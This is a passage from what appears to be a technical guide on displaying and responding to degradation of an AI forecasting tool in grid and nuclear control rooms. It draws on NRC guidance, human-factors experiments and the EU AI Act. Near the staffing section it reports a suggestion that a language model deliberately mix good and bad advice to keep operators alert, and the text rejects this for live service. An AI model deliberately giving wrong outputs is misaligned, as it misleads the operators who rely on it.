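A model's own statement of confidence can still be a useful input to the indicator. A plant's engineers could grade 200 past diagnoses and sort them by the confidence the model had stated. If 120 of the 150 "highly confident" diagnoses were right, but only 25 of the other 50, the statement helps predict accuracy. The indicator beside a new "highly confident" diagnosis could then read "diagnoses like this one were right in 80% of cases". If both groups were right equally often, the engineers should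 leave the statement off the screen. They would also have to grade a new set whenever the supplier changed the model, because the same words might then correspond to a different level of accuracy.

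## What should a status display show about the AI system itself?

A quality indicator is attached to a single output, so it disappears when the output does. If the grid tool stops forecasting for one region, operators see no indicator for that region. They therefore also need a status display for the AI function as a whole. Designers can take much of it from the NRC's guidance for nuclear control rooms, although that guidance covers conventional digital instruments, not trained models.

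### The NRC's guidelines on degraded conditions

NRC staff use a guide called NUREG-0700 to review the displays and controls of nuclear control rooms. Its third revision, from July 2020, includes a Section 14 on degraded conditions, which the NRC reprinted in its 2025 report together with the research behind it. The section contains 16 guidelines in four groups:

- Monitoring: operators should have a picture of the instrumentation system, with its overall status at the top level and details below. They should be able to compare each part's performance with what they expect, and to request a check without disturbing the plant.
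- Changes: the display should notify operators of important changes and help them find the cause. Information that is no longer valid should look distinctly different, and a failure that affects operators' work should set off an alarm.
- Source and validity: operators should be able to tell where a value came from and whether it has passed its checks.
- Backup: a backup should exist, and the display should help operators switch to it.

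*The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010) contains a first version without the group on backup. Other parts are much older. For example, the advice to label each value with its quality goes back to a 1981 document.

Many of the guidelines suit an AI function as they stand, but a few need changing:

| NRC guideline | Change for an AI function |
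|---|---|
| Show a sign that the system is working, such as the date and time | A clock proves only that the screen is updating, so add the time of the last forecast and of the last passed test |
| Make a failed instrument obvious, for example by a reading off the scale | A wrong forecast usually stays on the scale, so the software has to cross it out or remove it |
| Sound an alarm when a system can no longer do its job | Define the job in numbers, such as the largest error that a decision can tolerate |
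| Distinguish between values that people entered, sensors measured and software calculated | Add a separate mark for values from a trained model |
| Label data as valid, invalid or unvalidated | List the checks that a forecast has passed |

The last change is necessary because the NRC calls data unvalidated when nobody can check their accuracy. By that definition, every forecast is unvalidated until the meters record the true loading. Showing "unvalidated" beside all 200 lines would give the operator no useful information, but "inputs checked, agrees with power-flow study" would help her.

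Under the guidelines, operators should learn of a loss of redundancy, meaning that a spare has failed while the main system still works. If the power-flow study stops running, the AI tool's forecasts are as good as before, but operators can no longer compare them with the study's results. The status display should show that loss even though the AI tool is working properly.

The NRC warns that averaging a failed instrument with good ones can mask the failure. The same can happen in a forecasting tool that averages several models. If four models forecast a line at 85% and a broken fifth forecasts it at 40%, the average is 76%, which looks ordinary. The software should check each model's forecast before averaging them, and the status display should show how many models contributed.

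### Calculated values that hide a fault

The distinction between measured and calculated values can decide whether operators are able to detect a fault at all. The NRC explains this with a tank that has one pipe in and one pipe out. Sensors measure the level and the outflow, but no sensor measures the inflow. The software calculates it instead:

inflow = outflow + *A* × (rise in level per minute)

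where *A* is the area of the tank's base. Suppose *A* is 10 square metres and 500 litres a minute flow in and out, so the true level is steady. The level sensor then starts to drift upwards by one centimetre a minute. For the software, this looks like an extra 100 litres of water every minute, so it reports an inflow of 600 litres.

The operator now sees a rising level and more water entering than leaving. The two readings agree only because the software calculated one from the other. She cannot detect the fault from this screen, however closely she looks, because a real rise would look exactly the same. According to the NRC, operators learn to trust their instruments and are unlikely to suspect the sensor.

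With a flow meter on the inlet pipe, the operator would see 500 litres going in, 500 litres going out and a rising level. These readings conflict, but they wouldn't show whether the level sensor was faulty or water was entering from an unmeasured source. If the level sensor drifted downwards, the tank would appear to leak. In either case, the operator would know that something was wrong, and a second level sensor could show whether the first was faulty.

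On 29 June 2006, a software error at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida made the calculated flow of feedwater slightly too low. Another calculation used that flow to work out the reactor's power, so the control room display also showed a power that was too low. An operator raised the power and unknowingly exceeded the maximum the plant's licence allowed.

The NRC reviews an experiment in which Reising and Sanderson tested how well people can tell a failed sensor from a failed process. Four groups of 11 college students ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Two groups used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. The other two used a graphical display that showed how the quantities should relate, for example with a line that slopes when inflow and outflow differ. For each type of display, one group had a sensor for every value, and the other had some values calculated by software.

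| Display | Sensor for every value | Some values calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical | Best of the four groups | Worst, below 50% correct |
| Conventional diagram | In between, below 50% correct | In between, below 50% correct |

The graphical display helped most when every value had its own sensor, because a failed sensor then broke the expected pattern. When values were calculated instead, the pattern stayed intact despite the failure, which misled people. The participants were students operating a simple plant, so the percentages probably don't apply to trained operators. The explanation should still hold for them, since expertise can't replace a missing measurement.

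An AI function can create the same problem on a grid screen. Suppose line A brings 300 megawatts into a substation, and lines B and C carry away 180 and 120. The meter on line C fails, and a model trained on balanced flows estimates the missing reading from the other two, giving 120. Later the meter on line B drifts down to 150, although the line still carries 180. The model now gives about 150 for line C, and the operators see what looks like power shifting from line B to line C. With a working meter on line C, the outgoing readings would have added up to 270 megawatts, which doesn't match the 300 coming in.

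A filled-in value should therefore never count as evidence that another reading is right. The software that checks the meter on line B should treat line C as missing, even though the screen shows a number for it. Operators also need to see which values came from the model, perhaps marked with a dashed outline, and to be able to open a list of the measurements the model used to estimate each one.

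It is better to keep the dashed outline for values from a trained model than to put it on every calculated value. The NRC notes that much of the safety-critical information in digital control rooms is already calculated, and that operators could not easily cope with all the raw measurements. If nearly everything had a dashed outline, operators would soon stop noticing it.

### A graph that one sensor can ruin

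A display can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming unreadable. Moray and colleagues' graphical display joined 35 sensor readings into one curve, and it improved the detection of plant faults overall. But when a single sensor failed, the curve lost its physical meaning and became extremely hard to interpret, although the plant was running normally. The same failure on a display with separate gauges left 34 usable readings. The researchers warned that such graphical displays can fail catastrophically, and that designers need to know how they fail as well as how they work.

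St-Cyr's later version of the water-tank experiment, again with students, supports the warning. This time he added random error only to selected sensors. Participants with a plain diagram performed as well as before, but those with additional graphics performed worse. The group with additional graphics had relied on them when the readings were good, and had to change strategy as the error grew.

Other research shows that graphics help operators, especially in unexpected situations, so the NRC doesn't conclude that designers should avoid them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends displays in which separate readings form a pattern, so that people can recognise an unusual event before they know what it is. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) drew up its 14 design rules from 120 articles and revised them with comments from 21 practitioners, but did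 not measure whether the rules improve operators' performance.

A garbled curve at least shows the operator that something is wrong. If a trained model replaced the failed reading with an estimate, the curve would look normal and the operator would lose that clue. One compromise is to include the estimate but draw the affected part of the curve as a dashed line. The 34 good readings should remain available as separate numbers, in line with the NRC's advice that operators be able to look up individual sensors when a check fails.

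### Norman's case for more feedback

A status display needs to draw attention to slow changes as well as give accurate readings. Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people wrongly blame automation for accidents caused by poor feedback. One of his examples is the China Airlines flight on which the autopilot compensated for a weak engine.

In that case an airliner was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further, and none of the three crew members noticed the wheel. The flight engineer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying when it shouldn't have been, and told the captain. The captain then saw the wheel's position and had the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft began to roll. By then one side held about 2,000 pounds more fuel than the other.

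Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more. He could have said this without knowing the cause, just as the flight engineer mentioned that the tank was emptying without knowing why.

Norman's third example involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while its captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. The first officer had told him they were too low and received no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. Norman used the case to argue that a silent human can be as dangerous as a silent machine. The case also slightly weakens his comparison with the autopilot, because human colleagues do not always provide the feedback he wanted from machines.

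An AI function could give some of this feedback with simple arithmetic. If automatic controls use reserve generators to make up for errors in a demand forecast, the status display could show "reserve covering forecast errors: 300 megawatts, usually 100". Operators would see the correction growing while the frequency was still normal. Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend showing a value next to past and expected ones, because people can seldom see a change from a single number.

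However, people may not use the extra information. Norman acknowledged that the crews in his examples technically already had the information they needed, and that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well. He was sure only that giving each instrument its own alarm with a single threshold was a bad way to do it. In a later essay on self-driving cars, he repeated that automation is most dangerous when it is almost complete, because its supervisors come to expect it to work.

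### Tests of automation transparency

Researchers have tested a version of Norman's idea as "automation transparency", a term with two opposite meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing into" automation, where operators can observe its goals and activity, from "seeing through" it, where it works so smoothly that they don't notice it. A supplier who promises a transparent AI function could mean either.

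Skraaning and colleagues' example of the second kind is MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. Status displays are meant to let people see what automation is doing, but MCAS developers' emails with the regulator showed that they had intentionally designed it to work unseen. The researchers count it as a failure of transparency design that contributed to the aircraft's fatal accidents.

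*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of individual automated components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The results appeared to confirm that this helps operators. In the third, automation carried out procedures and took control of the plant, and separate displays represented it as an agent. This experiment did not confirm the benefits seen in the first two.

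The third experiment differed both in what the automation did and in how the displays presented it, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Operators may find it easy to use information about a valve's controller when it appears beside the valve, while a separate display may take their attention away from the plant. If so, the grid tool's status should appear on the main map as well as on its own panel. For example, when a weather station drops out, the map should mark the lines that depend on it.

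The tests closest to modern AI come mostly from military research on computer agents that advise people. Many of them use a scheme called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, which adds information in three steps: what the agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the results up to 2020 and found them weak:

| Measure | Effect of more transparency |
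|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes better, but not consistently at each step |
| Mental workload | Mostly no clear effect; in one experiment, large effects on some aspects of workload |
| Trust | Convincing in some experiments, limited to parts of the data in another |
| Awareness of the situation | Small improvements in one experiment, none in another |

The designs also differed so much that the same information could appear at the first step in one display and at the second in another. These experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the scheme, but they suggest that a designer should not add an explanation to the screen simply because more transparency sounds better.

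In a control room, a status display should show information that could change what an operator does. For example, if it shows that data from a weather station is missing, she can distrust the forecasts for the area around it. Knowing how much each of the model's 300 inputs mattered is unlikely to help her during a shift, though an engineer may want that information later.

There is also little evidence on displays that summarise a whole plant. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024) note in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* that few documents record how such displays affect performance, even though control rooms use them widely enough for Halden to study two designs. Any complete screen, including the one below, is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

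### A status screen for the grid tool

The grid tool's status display could have three levels. The first is a single line on a screen the whole shift can see, such as "Forecasts: limited, one weather station faulty". Hill and colleagues call such shared screens "comfort displays" in their guide for Fermilab. The second level explains the line in seven rows, and the third holds the engineers' charts and logs.

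The table shows the second level at 14:10 on a hot afternoon in three situations. In the degraded situation, a thermometer at the Millbrook weather station has been stuck at 12 °C since 11:00. In the last, the forecasting program stopped at 13:20.

| Row | Normal | Degraded | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | On, 200 of 200 lines | Limited: do not rely on 12 lines near Millbrook | Off since 13:20, use the power-flow study |
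| Age of data | Forecast 10 minutes, oldest input 15 (limit 30) | Forecast 10 minutes, oldest input 15 (limit 30) | Last forecast 50 minutes old, removed from the map |
| Missing inputs | 0 of 40 weather stations | 1 of 40: Millbrook, same reading since 11:00 | Not checked since 13:20 |
| Model version | 4.2, since 3 June | 4.2, since 3 June | 4.2 when it stopped |
| Last passed test | 02:00 today, 200 stored cases | 02:00 today, 200 stored cases | 02:00 today; no answer to a test at 13:30 |
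| Recent accuracy | 95 of the last 100 checked forecasts right, up to yesterday | 95 of the last 100 checked forecasts right, up to yesterday | No current value |
| Independent comparison | Within 3 points of the power-flow study (usually 4 or less) | 11 points apart on one line (usually 4 or less) | None, no forecast to compare |

In the degraded case, four of the seven rows look the same as in normal service. The thermometer still reports on time, the unchanged model passed its test on stored inputs, and the accuracy count ends with yesterday's results. Only the missing input and the comparison show the fault, and the mode row gives an instruction based on them. A display with fewer rows might have shown nothing wrong.

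Other faults would appear in other rows. An unannounced update should change the model version. If the supplier kept the old number, the nightly test could still give different answers. The new batteries would lower the recent accuracy over several days and widen the gap to the power-flow study. An operator who finds several forecasts odd could see from the version row that the model changed the night before.

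The mode row has to name the missing functions as well as the mode. The controller at Zurich in 2002 knew the system was in fallback mode but not that this had removed a warning. A grid operator who saw only "Limited" would likewise know the mode but not which functions were missing.

When a display shows how many lines have forecasts, the total must come from a fixed list of the grid's lines, which the AI tool can't change. If the software counts only the forecasts it receives, the screen will show "188 of 188" instead of "188 of 200" after the tool loses a region of 12 lines. The same applies to counts of weather stations and of the models that contribute to an average.

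Jalaeian and colleagues recommend permanent displays for complex and uncertain situations, which clearly include a grid on a hot afternoon. Displays that pop up only under certain conditions can save space, but they consider these suitable for simple situations with little uncertainty. A permanent display also avoids the risk that a panel stays hidden because the program that should open it has stopped.

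### Why blank or green must not mean "not checked"

The same ambiguity affects any display that uses a blank area to mean that all is well. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, describe a fault-detection system they tried with licensed crews in a nuclear simulator. Its turbine display has an area for fault warnings that stays dormant, indicating normal operation, when the system detects no fault. The area could look the same after the fault detector has stopped, unless another part of the screen shows that the detector is running.

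A green light can be worse than a blank space because operators take it to mean that all is well. In the earlier example, a shift with a working monitor and no alarm left a chance of about one in 20,000 that degradation had just begun unnoticed. If the monitor has stopped and the light is green by default, the chance is the base rate of one in 1,000, about 20 times as high. It is higher still if a single fault can both stop the monitor and degrade the forecasts.

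The captain on Cape Cod created a human version of this problem. He rarely answered even when he was well, so the first officer could not tell from his silence whether he was well. Norman cites a simulator study by United Airlines in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

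The NRC describes a nuclear plant where a computerised panel of alarm lights locked up and the crew did not notice for over an hour. An operator found out only when an alarm came through on a separate printer and the matching light stayed dark. The panel gave no adequate sign of its own failure, and nobody had trained the operators to check regularly that it was working.

The grid tool's display therefore needs at least three results for each check: passed, failed and not checked. "Not checked" should have its own colour and a text label such as "not checked since 13:20", because an operator may overlook or misread a colour. After a new installation or a restart, each row should show "not checked" until a result arrives.

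Every passing result should also expire. If the monitor checks the weather stations every five minutes, a green row could turn to "not checked" after ten minutes without a new result. The timer has to run in the display program rather than in the monitor, because the monitor cannot report that it has stopped.

The display program can itself freeze while all its rows are green. In March 2006 the emergency data system at St. Lucie failed twice, and the screens in the plant's technical support centre stayed essentially static during a training exercise. A running clock like the NRC's reveals a frozen screen if it shows seconds and the same program draws both the clock and the rows, because the clock will stop too, for example at 14:10:32. If the computer's operating system draws the clock separately, it may keep running after the display freezes.

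Operators who are still in doubt should be able to run a check themselves, as the NRC recommends. A button on the grid display could run the forecasting program on one stored case and show the result within a minute, in a separate window so that nobody mistakes it for a live forecast. If no result arrives in that time, the display should report a failed check instead of leaving the previous green result in place.

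## What should operators do once degradation is signalled?

A signal about the AI function helps operators only if they have a useful response and enough time to carry it out. When the panel of alarm lights locked up at a nuclear plant, the crew had no procedure for working without it, according to the NRC. At the Uljin plant in South Korea, a software error started pumps and moved valves without a command. The operators coped, and the plant then added an alarm for network failures and a written procedure for responding to them.

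### A response procedure for the grid alarm

Suppose the grid operators get an alarm because no new forecast has arrived for 40 minutes and one line is at 95% of its limit. At worst, the line could reach its limit 30 minutes later. The procedure could fit on half a page:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likely cause | The forecasting program or its weather feed has stopped |
| Check | Read the line's meter, and the time of the last forecast on the status display |
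| Action | Run the power-flow study for the next hour, and redirect power if it gives 100% or more |
| Time limit | If there is no result 15 minutes after the alarm, redirect power anyway |
| Whom to tell | The shift supervisor at once, and the engineer on call as soon as the line is safe |

Redirecting power takes five minutes, and the designers want ten minutes in reserve, so the operator has to start no later than 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 minutes after the alarm. Redirecting power without a study result may mean paying for more expensive generation that wasn't needed. But the operator can do it without knowing what went wrong, and the time limit means she doesn't have to decide under pressure how long to investigate.

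The check should be able to rule out the likely cause. If the last forecast is five minutes old, the forecasting program is running and the fault is probably in the monitor. The action must not depend on the AI function, so the power-flow study needs a demand forecast from another source.

### Four ways to carry on

After the first response, the operators still have to get through the rest of the shift. They have four main options:

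| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with extra checks | The problem is small or unconfirmed | Time for every check, and some errors still get through |
| Restrict the AI function | The operators know which outputs are affected | A wrong boundary leaves bad outputs in use |
| Switch to a simpler method | The problem is widespread or its extent is unknown | The simpler method may be less accurate |
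| Work manually | The simpler method has failed too | The most work, and larger safety margins |

Take the stuck thermometer at Millbrook, which affects 12 of the 200 lines. Suppose the AI tool is still right for 95% of the other lines but for only 40% of those 12, and the power-flow study is right for 85% of all lines. The expected number of wrong forecasts is then:

- about 17 if the operators keep using the tool for every line (188 × 5% + 12 × 60%)
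- about 11 if they use the study for the 12 lines and the tool for the rest (188 × 5% + 12 × 15%)
- 30 if they switch to the study for every line (200 × 15%)

Switching everything off produces the most errors here, even though it feels cautious. But this count treats all errors alike, and one bad forecast for a line near its limit can matter more than 20 for lines at half load. The restriction also works only if someone knows which lines the thermometer affects. After an unannounced update, nobody knows that at first, so the study is the safer choice for any line near its limit.

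Bye recommends applying a similar restriction, which he calls confinement, before an AI controller enters service. If the controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and separate safety systems can deal with the consequences of a failure. An AI function is also easier to restrict later if engineers divide it by region from the start.

Operators need a separate instruction for late output. The NRC describes an operator who raises a pump's speed, sees no change because the display lags, and raises it again. The pump then runs much too fast, and she overcorrects in the same way when she tries to slow it down. If the status display shows a delay of two minutes, operators should make one change and wait at least that long before making another.

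### Automatic switch-off or the operator's choice

Software can withdraw a bad output within seconds, even if every operator is on the phone. This also removes a wrong number that people might otherwise follow, as many did with inaccurate medical advice in the experiments.

But an automatic switch-off also reacts to false alarms. With the single check described earlier, the software would switch off a healthy tool about seven times a year and a degraded one about twice in three years. If two independent checks had to agree, it would switch off a healthy tool only about once in 14 years. A heatwave could set off both checks at once, so needless switch-offs would probably be more frequent than that, and they would come on the days when operators most wanted a forecast.

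The handover itself can do harm. According to the NRC, an unplanned change from automatic to manual work creates a high workload and often changes crew members' roles. The operators also have to work out what the automation was doing before they can take over. In slides on human reliability, Boring (2019) treats failure to transfer to a backup procedure as a separate error from the computer failure that made the transfer necessary. If the grid tool switches off just after a storm has tripped three lines, the operators must start a power-flow study while they are still dealing with the storm.

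The best arrangement depends on what the software withdraws. It can cross out a single forecast automatically when an input is missing, because the operator loses only one number and can see which one. A compromise for the whole tool is to display a message such as "Forecasts will switch off in ten minutes unless you keep them on". The operator can use the ten minutes to start the study, or postpone the switch-off if she is busy and knows the forecasts are still good enough. If she does nothing, the tool switches off, so safety doesn't depend on her noticing the message.

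An AI function that controls equipment needs a faster response. If a trained model that controls the level in a tank fails, a person who hasn't been watching the tank may not be able to take over in time, so the software should pass control to a conventional controller or close the valves. In the chemical-industry case Bye describes, a conventional controller was not an option, so the fallback would have to be a safe shutdown.

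When control passes to people, the NRC wants the display to show that manual control is now required, along with the necessary steps or where to find them. NRC staff also warn in their guidance that a system may detect a failure and still not reconfigure itself, so after any automatic change, the operator should first check that the backup is producing results.

### Nuclear crews who lost their computer-based procedures

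The best-known observations of such a handover come from the Swiss nuclear plant Beznau. In 1997 Roth and O'Hara watched five of its crews train on new computer systems in a full-scale simulator, which they described in the NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002). One system displayed the emergency procedures, read the plant's measurements and checked whether each step was satisfied, so the shift supervisor could follow a procedure almost alone while the other operators watched the plant.

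Each crew then faced a small leak of reactor coolant. At step 10 of the first emergency procedure, the instructors turned off all the new computer systems and told the crew that they had lost the plant computer. The supervisor had to find the same place in the paper procedure, the operators at the control board had to read measurements out to him again, and the shift engineer had to track the main safety functions on paper. According to the NRC's later review, the procedure went from a one-person task to a three-person task.

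All five crews managed the change smoothly. Afterwards they said they had missed the trend graphs most and the computer-based procedures second. But the conditions were favourable. The accident was simple, the computer failed early, and the crews had years of practice with paper and only days with the new system. Roth and O'Hara took no quantitative measurements. The NRC expects the change to be harder for crews who normally use the computer and rarely work together on paper.

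The crews also had to decide when to override a system that was still running. In one session, the software recommended cooling the plant faster because the average rate over the past hour was within the limit of 55 degrees an hour. The board operators saw that the recent rate was already above 60 and persuaded the supervisor not to speed up the cooling. The instructor said that other crews had followed the recommendation, which he considered wrong. In another session, a failed sensor caused the software to direct the crew to the wrong emergency procedure. They realised this when a step called for adding boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, although the reaction was already under control.

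Roth and O'Hara saw three such cases, and in two of them someone other than the supervisor noticed the problem. The supervisor was using the software, while his colleagues were looking at alarms, trends and the control board. "Continue with extra checks" therefore works better if a second person makes the checks from other sources. The supervisor also has to announce important steps aloud, so that the second person knows what he is about to do.

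### Does more automation make recovery harder?

The Beznau crews lost a system that read measurements and evaluated steps but could not operate any equipment. A crew might find it harder to recover from losing a system that did more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. "DOA" means degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does.

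Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation generally went with better performance while the automation worked (average rank correlation 0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34). It also went with poorer awareness of the situation. The harm seemed most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. By that result, losing a tool that forecasts line loading should be easier to cope with than losing one that recommends which lines to switch.

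Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model's prediction with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The operators tested a pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not significantly worsen the response to a failure, and it improved the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

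Wickens and colleagues conceded that their 18 experiments lacked real operators in complex settings, but they disputed the new test. In that test, a valve failed to close while the computer support kept working, and working support may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation had left them "out of the loop" did follow the model's prediction.

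Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, which would make laboratory results a poor basis for prediction.

The objection about the valve matters most for a control room that may lose its AI function, because a test is relevant there only if the support itself fails. The support did fail at Beznau, but every crew had the same degree of automation, so those observations can't settle the dispute either. Until someone tests professional crews with different degrees of automation when the support fails, it is prudent to assume that a tool that chooses actions needs a better-practised fallback than one that only forecasts.

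### Staffing and practice

The Beznau crews could put three people on a task that normally took one because the others were still in the room. If a plant cuts its crew because the computer has made some of the work unnecessary, it also removes the people who would do that work when the computer fails. The minimum crew should therefore be the number of people needed in the fallback mode.

A grid company can estimate in advance whether its operators will have time for the extra work. Suppose each of two operators has ten spare minutes an hour during a storm, and keeping the power-flow study up to date takes 30 minutes an hour. Together they are ten minutes short every hour. The company could put a third person on call or limit the study to the busiest lines, and it should decide before a storm so that operators don't have to make the choice during one.

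Real failures are too rare to give operators enough practice. If the grid tool needs switching off once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew does this about once in five years. Beznau's managers planned to include one switch to paper procedures in every training period. The operators also wanted to keep training on paper, which, according to one comment, was especially important for new operators with little training on the computer-based procedures. The NRC cites research in which training in manual work significantly improved how well air traffic control students recovered from the loss of automation. Under its guidance, operators should also learn when to override a degraded system and how to return to it after a repair.

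The grid company could run one quiet shift a month entirely on the power-flow study. The forecasts would be less accurate for those hours, but the crew would stay in practice and find out whether the study still worked.

Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored a system will be able to intervene. As a "wild idea", he suggests that a language model could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. This would be a useful exercise in a simulator, but in live service it would deliberately degrade the system. If the planners added false forecasts to 5% of cases, they would roughly double the grid tool's error rate, which is the change that the engineer's error count is meant to detect.

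### Shift change and the link to engineers

A restriction that one shift understands can be invisible to the next. The outgoing operator could leave a note like this:

"Forecasts have been limited since 14:10. Do not use them for the 12 lines near Millbrook, where a thermometer has been stuck since 11:00. Use the power-flow study instead. Its next run is due at 18:00. A technician is expected at 19:00, and the Millbrook alarm is shelved until 20:00."

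The handover note covers what is missing, what to use instead, which alarm is silenced and when something will change. Either the note or the status display could be out of date, so the incoming operator should compare them before her colleague leaves, while she can still ask about any differences.

Engineers need equally specific reports. An engineer can rerun the case if told "at 15:20 the tool gave 74% for this line and the study gave 85%", but "the forecasts look odd" is hard to investigate. The engineer should then tell the operators what he found, even if the forecast was right, or they may stop reporting. Beznau's managers were setting up a formal way to collect problems and suggestions, with a small group to decide on changes. They also said they had underestimated how much time operating staff would need to spend developing the new systems.

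Operators should be able to switch the AI function off without an engineer's permission, since they are responsible for the grid at that moment. Engineers should need the shift supervisor's agreement before they restart or update it. The supervisor can then refuse a change at a bad time, and someone in the control room will know to check the result.

### Returning the function to service

In 2003 FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server and did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again. Before the grid tool returns to service, the engineer and the operators should confirm that:

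1. the engineer has found the cause and removed it
2. the tool passes its test on stored cases
3. live data reach the tool, and new forecasts reach the operators' screen on schedule without anyone starting them by hand
4. the forecasts are accurate enough while the operators still rely on the study.

The first condition rules out some tempting repairs. The NRC cites an analysis by Geddes and colleagues of 322 events with digital systems in nuclear plants, which found that engineers often changed software to correct problems unrelated to software. Those problems could then return with the next software change. If an engineer tells the grid tool to ignore Millbrook but never replaces the thermometer, a later update may erase the instruction and bring the bad forecasts back.

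The amount of testing needed to meet the fourth condition depends on the fault. After operators replace a thermometer, a few hours of plausible readings that agree with a neighbouring station may be enough. A retrained model needs more testing, because a tool with a doubled error rate still has many days that look good. If operators check 200 forecasts and allow at most 14 errors, a healthy tool with a 5% error rate passes 92% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate passes 9% of the time.

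At 20 checks a day, this test would take ten days. The engineer can shorten it by running the new model on stored inputs from recent weeks, for which the meters have already recorded the right answers. He must leave out the days the new model was trained on, or the result will look too good. He should include the days when the old model failed. A replay bypasses the live data feed, so the tool also has to run beside the study for at least a day or two.

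The supervisor can then switch the tool back on at a quiet hour, tell the crew and update the status display. The engineer should keep checking more forecasts than usual for some time. In the events that Geddes and colleagues reviewed, most defects were found within one or two fuel cycles (usually 18 to 24 months each) after a system entered service.

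## What do regulators require, and how can a design be tested?

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of some AI systems to enable people to detect anomalies while the systems run. The Act sets no limit on how long detection may take or how often people may miss a fault, and its main duties don't start until December 2027. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have so far published mostly proposals and advice. A company that wants to know whether its operators would notice a degraded AI function has to test this itself, first in a simulator and then during normal service.

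### The EU AI Act's rules on degradation

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" systems divide the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the text that the European Commission publishes, five articles bear on degradation:

- *Article 13*: the provider's instructions must state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the necessary maintenance and its frequency.
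- *Article 14*: people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. This includes detecting anomalies and unexpected performance, overriding an output and stopping the system safely.
- *Article 15*: the system must be robust, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- *Article 26*: the deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a risk.
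- *Article 72*: the provider must keep monitoring the system after selling it, following a written plan.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a quality indicator or a status display, since a grid operator can hardly detect an anomaly such as a three-hour-old forecast without seeing the forecast's age. But the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and the only control it names is a stop button. It also calls for overseers to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. In the experiments described earlier, however, people missed failures largely because they had other work, and being aware of the tendency would not give them more time to check.

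The word "robust" probably covers drift. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the term to research on shifts in input data, such as those caused by a hospital's new X-ray machine. Shifts can also come from feedback, when a model's output changes the data it later receives. Article 15 requires providers to limit the harm from feedback in systems that "continue to learn" in service. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a grid tool that engineers retrain once a year on line loadings that operators changed by following the tool's forecasts.

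Article 14 lets an operator disregard the AI function at any time, and Article 26 may require the company to suspend it. Both rules depend on the company being able to manage without the function, yet Article 15 mentions backups only as an option. A grid company that had stopped running its power-flow study could switch off the AI tool and have nothing to replace it.

The North American rule on grid alarms is narrower but more specific, because it requires that operators be told when their alarm processor has failed. Technical standards should eventually add such details to the AI Act, but they are behind schedule.

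### Which control rooms the Act will cover

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the standards were delayed. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure (National Law Review). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

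Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have also been postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, so suppliers of infrastructure systems may have only three months to use them.

Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it does not cover every AI system in an electricity control room. Under the European Union's amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system intended solely to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function.

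The grid tool may or may not meet the definition. Its supplier might describe it as a way to use lines more efficiently, although operators rely on it to prevent overheating. The supplier's description determines the tool's intended purpose, but the second half of the definition depends on what happens when the tool fails. Authorities have not yet shown how they will apply the two halves together. A health monitor that uses a trained model might meet the definition more clearly than the tool it monitors, because its purpose is to reduce a risk.

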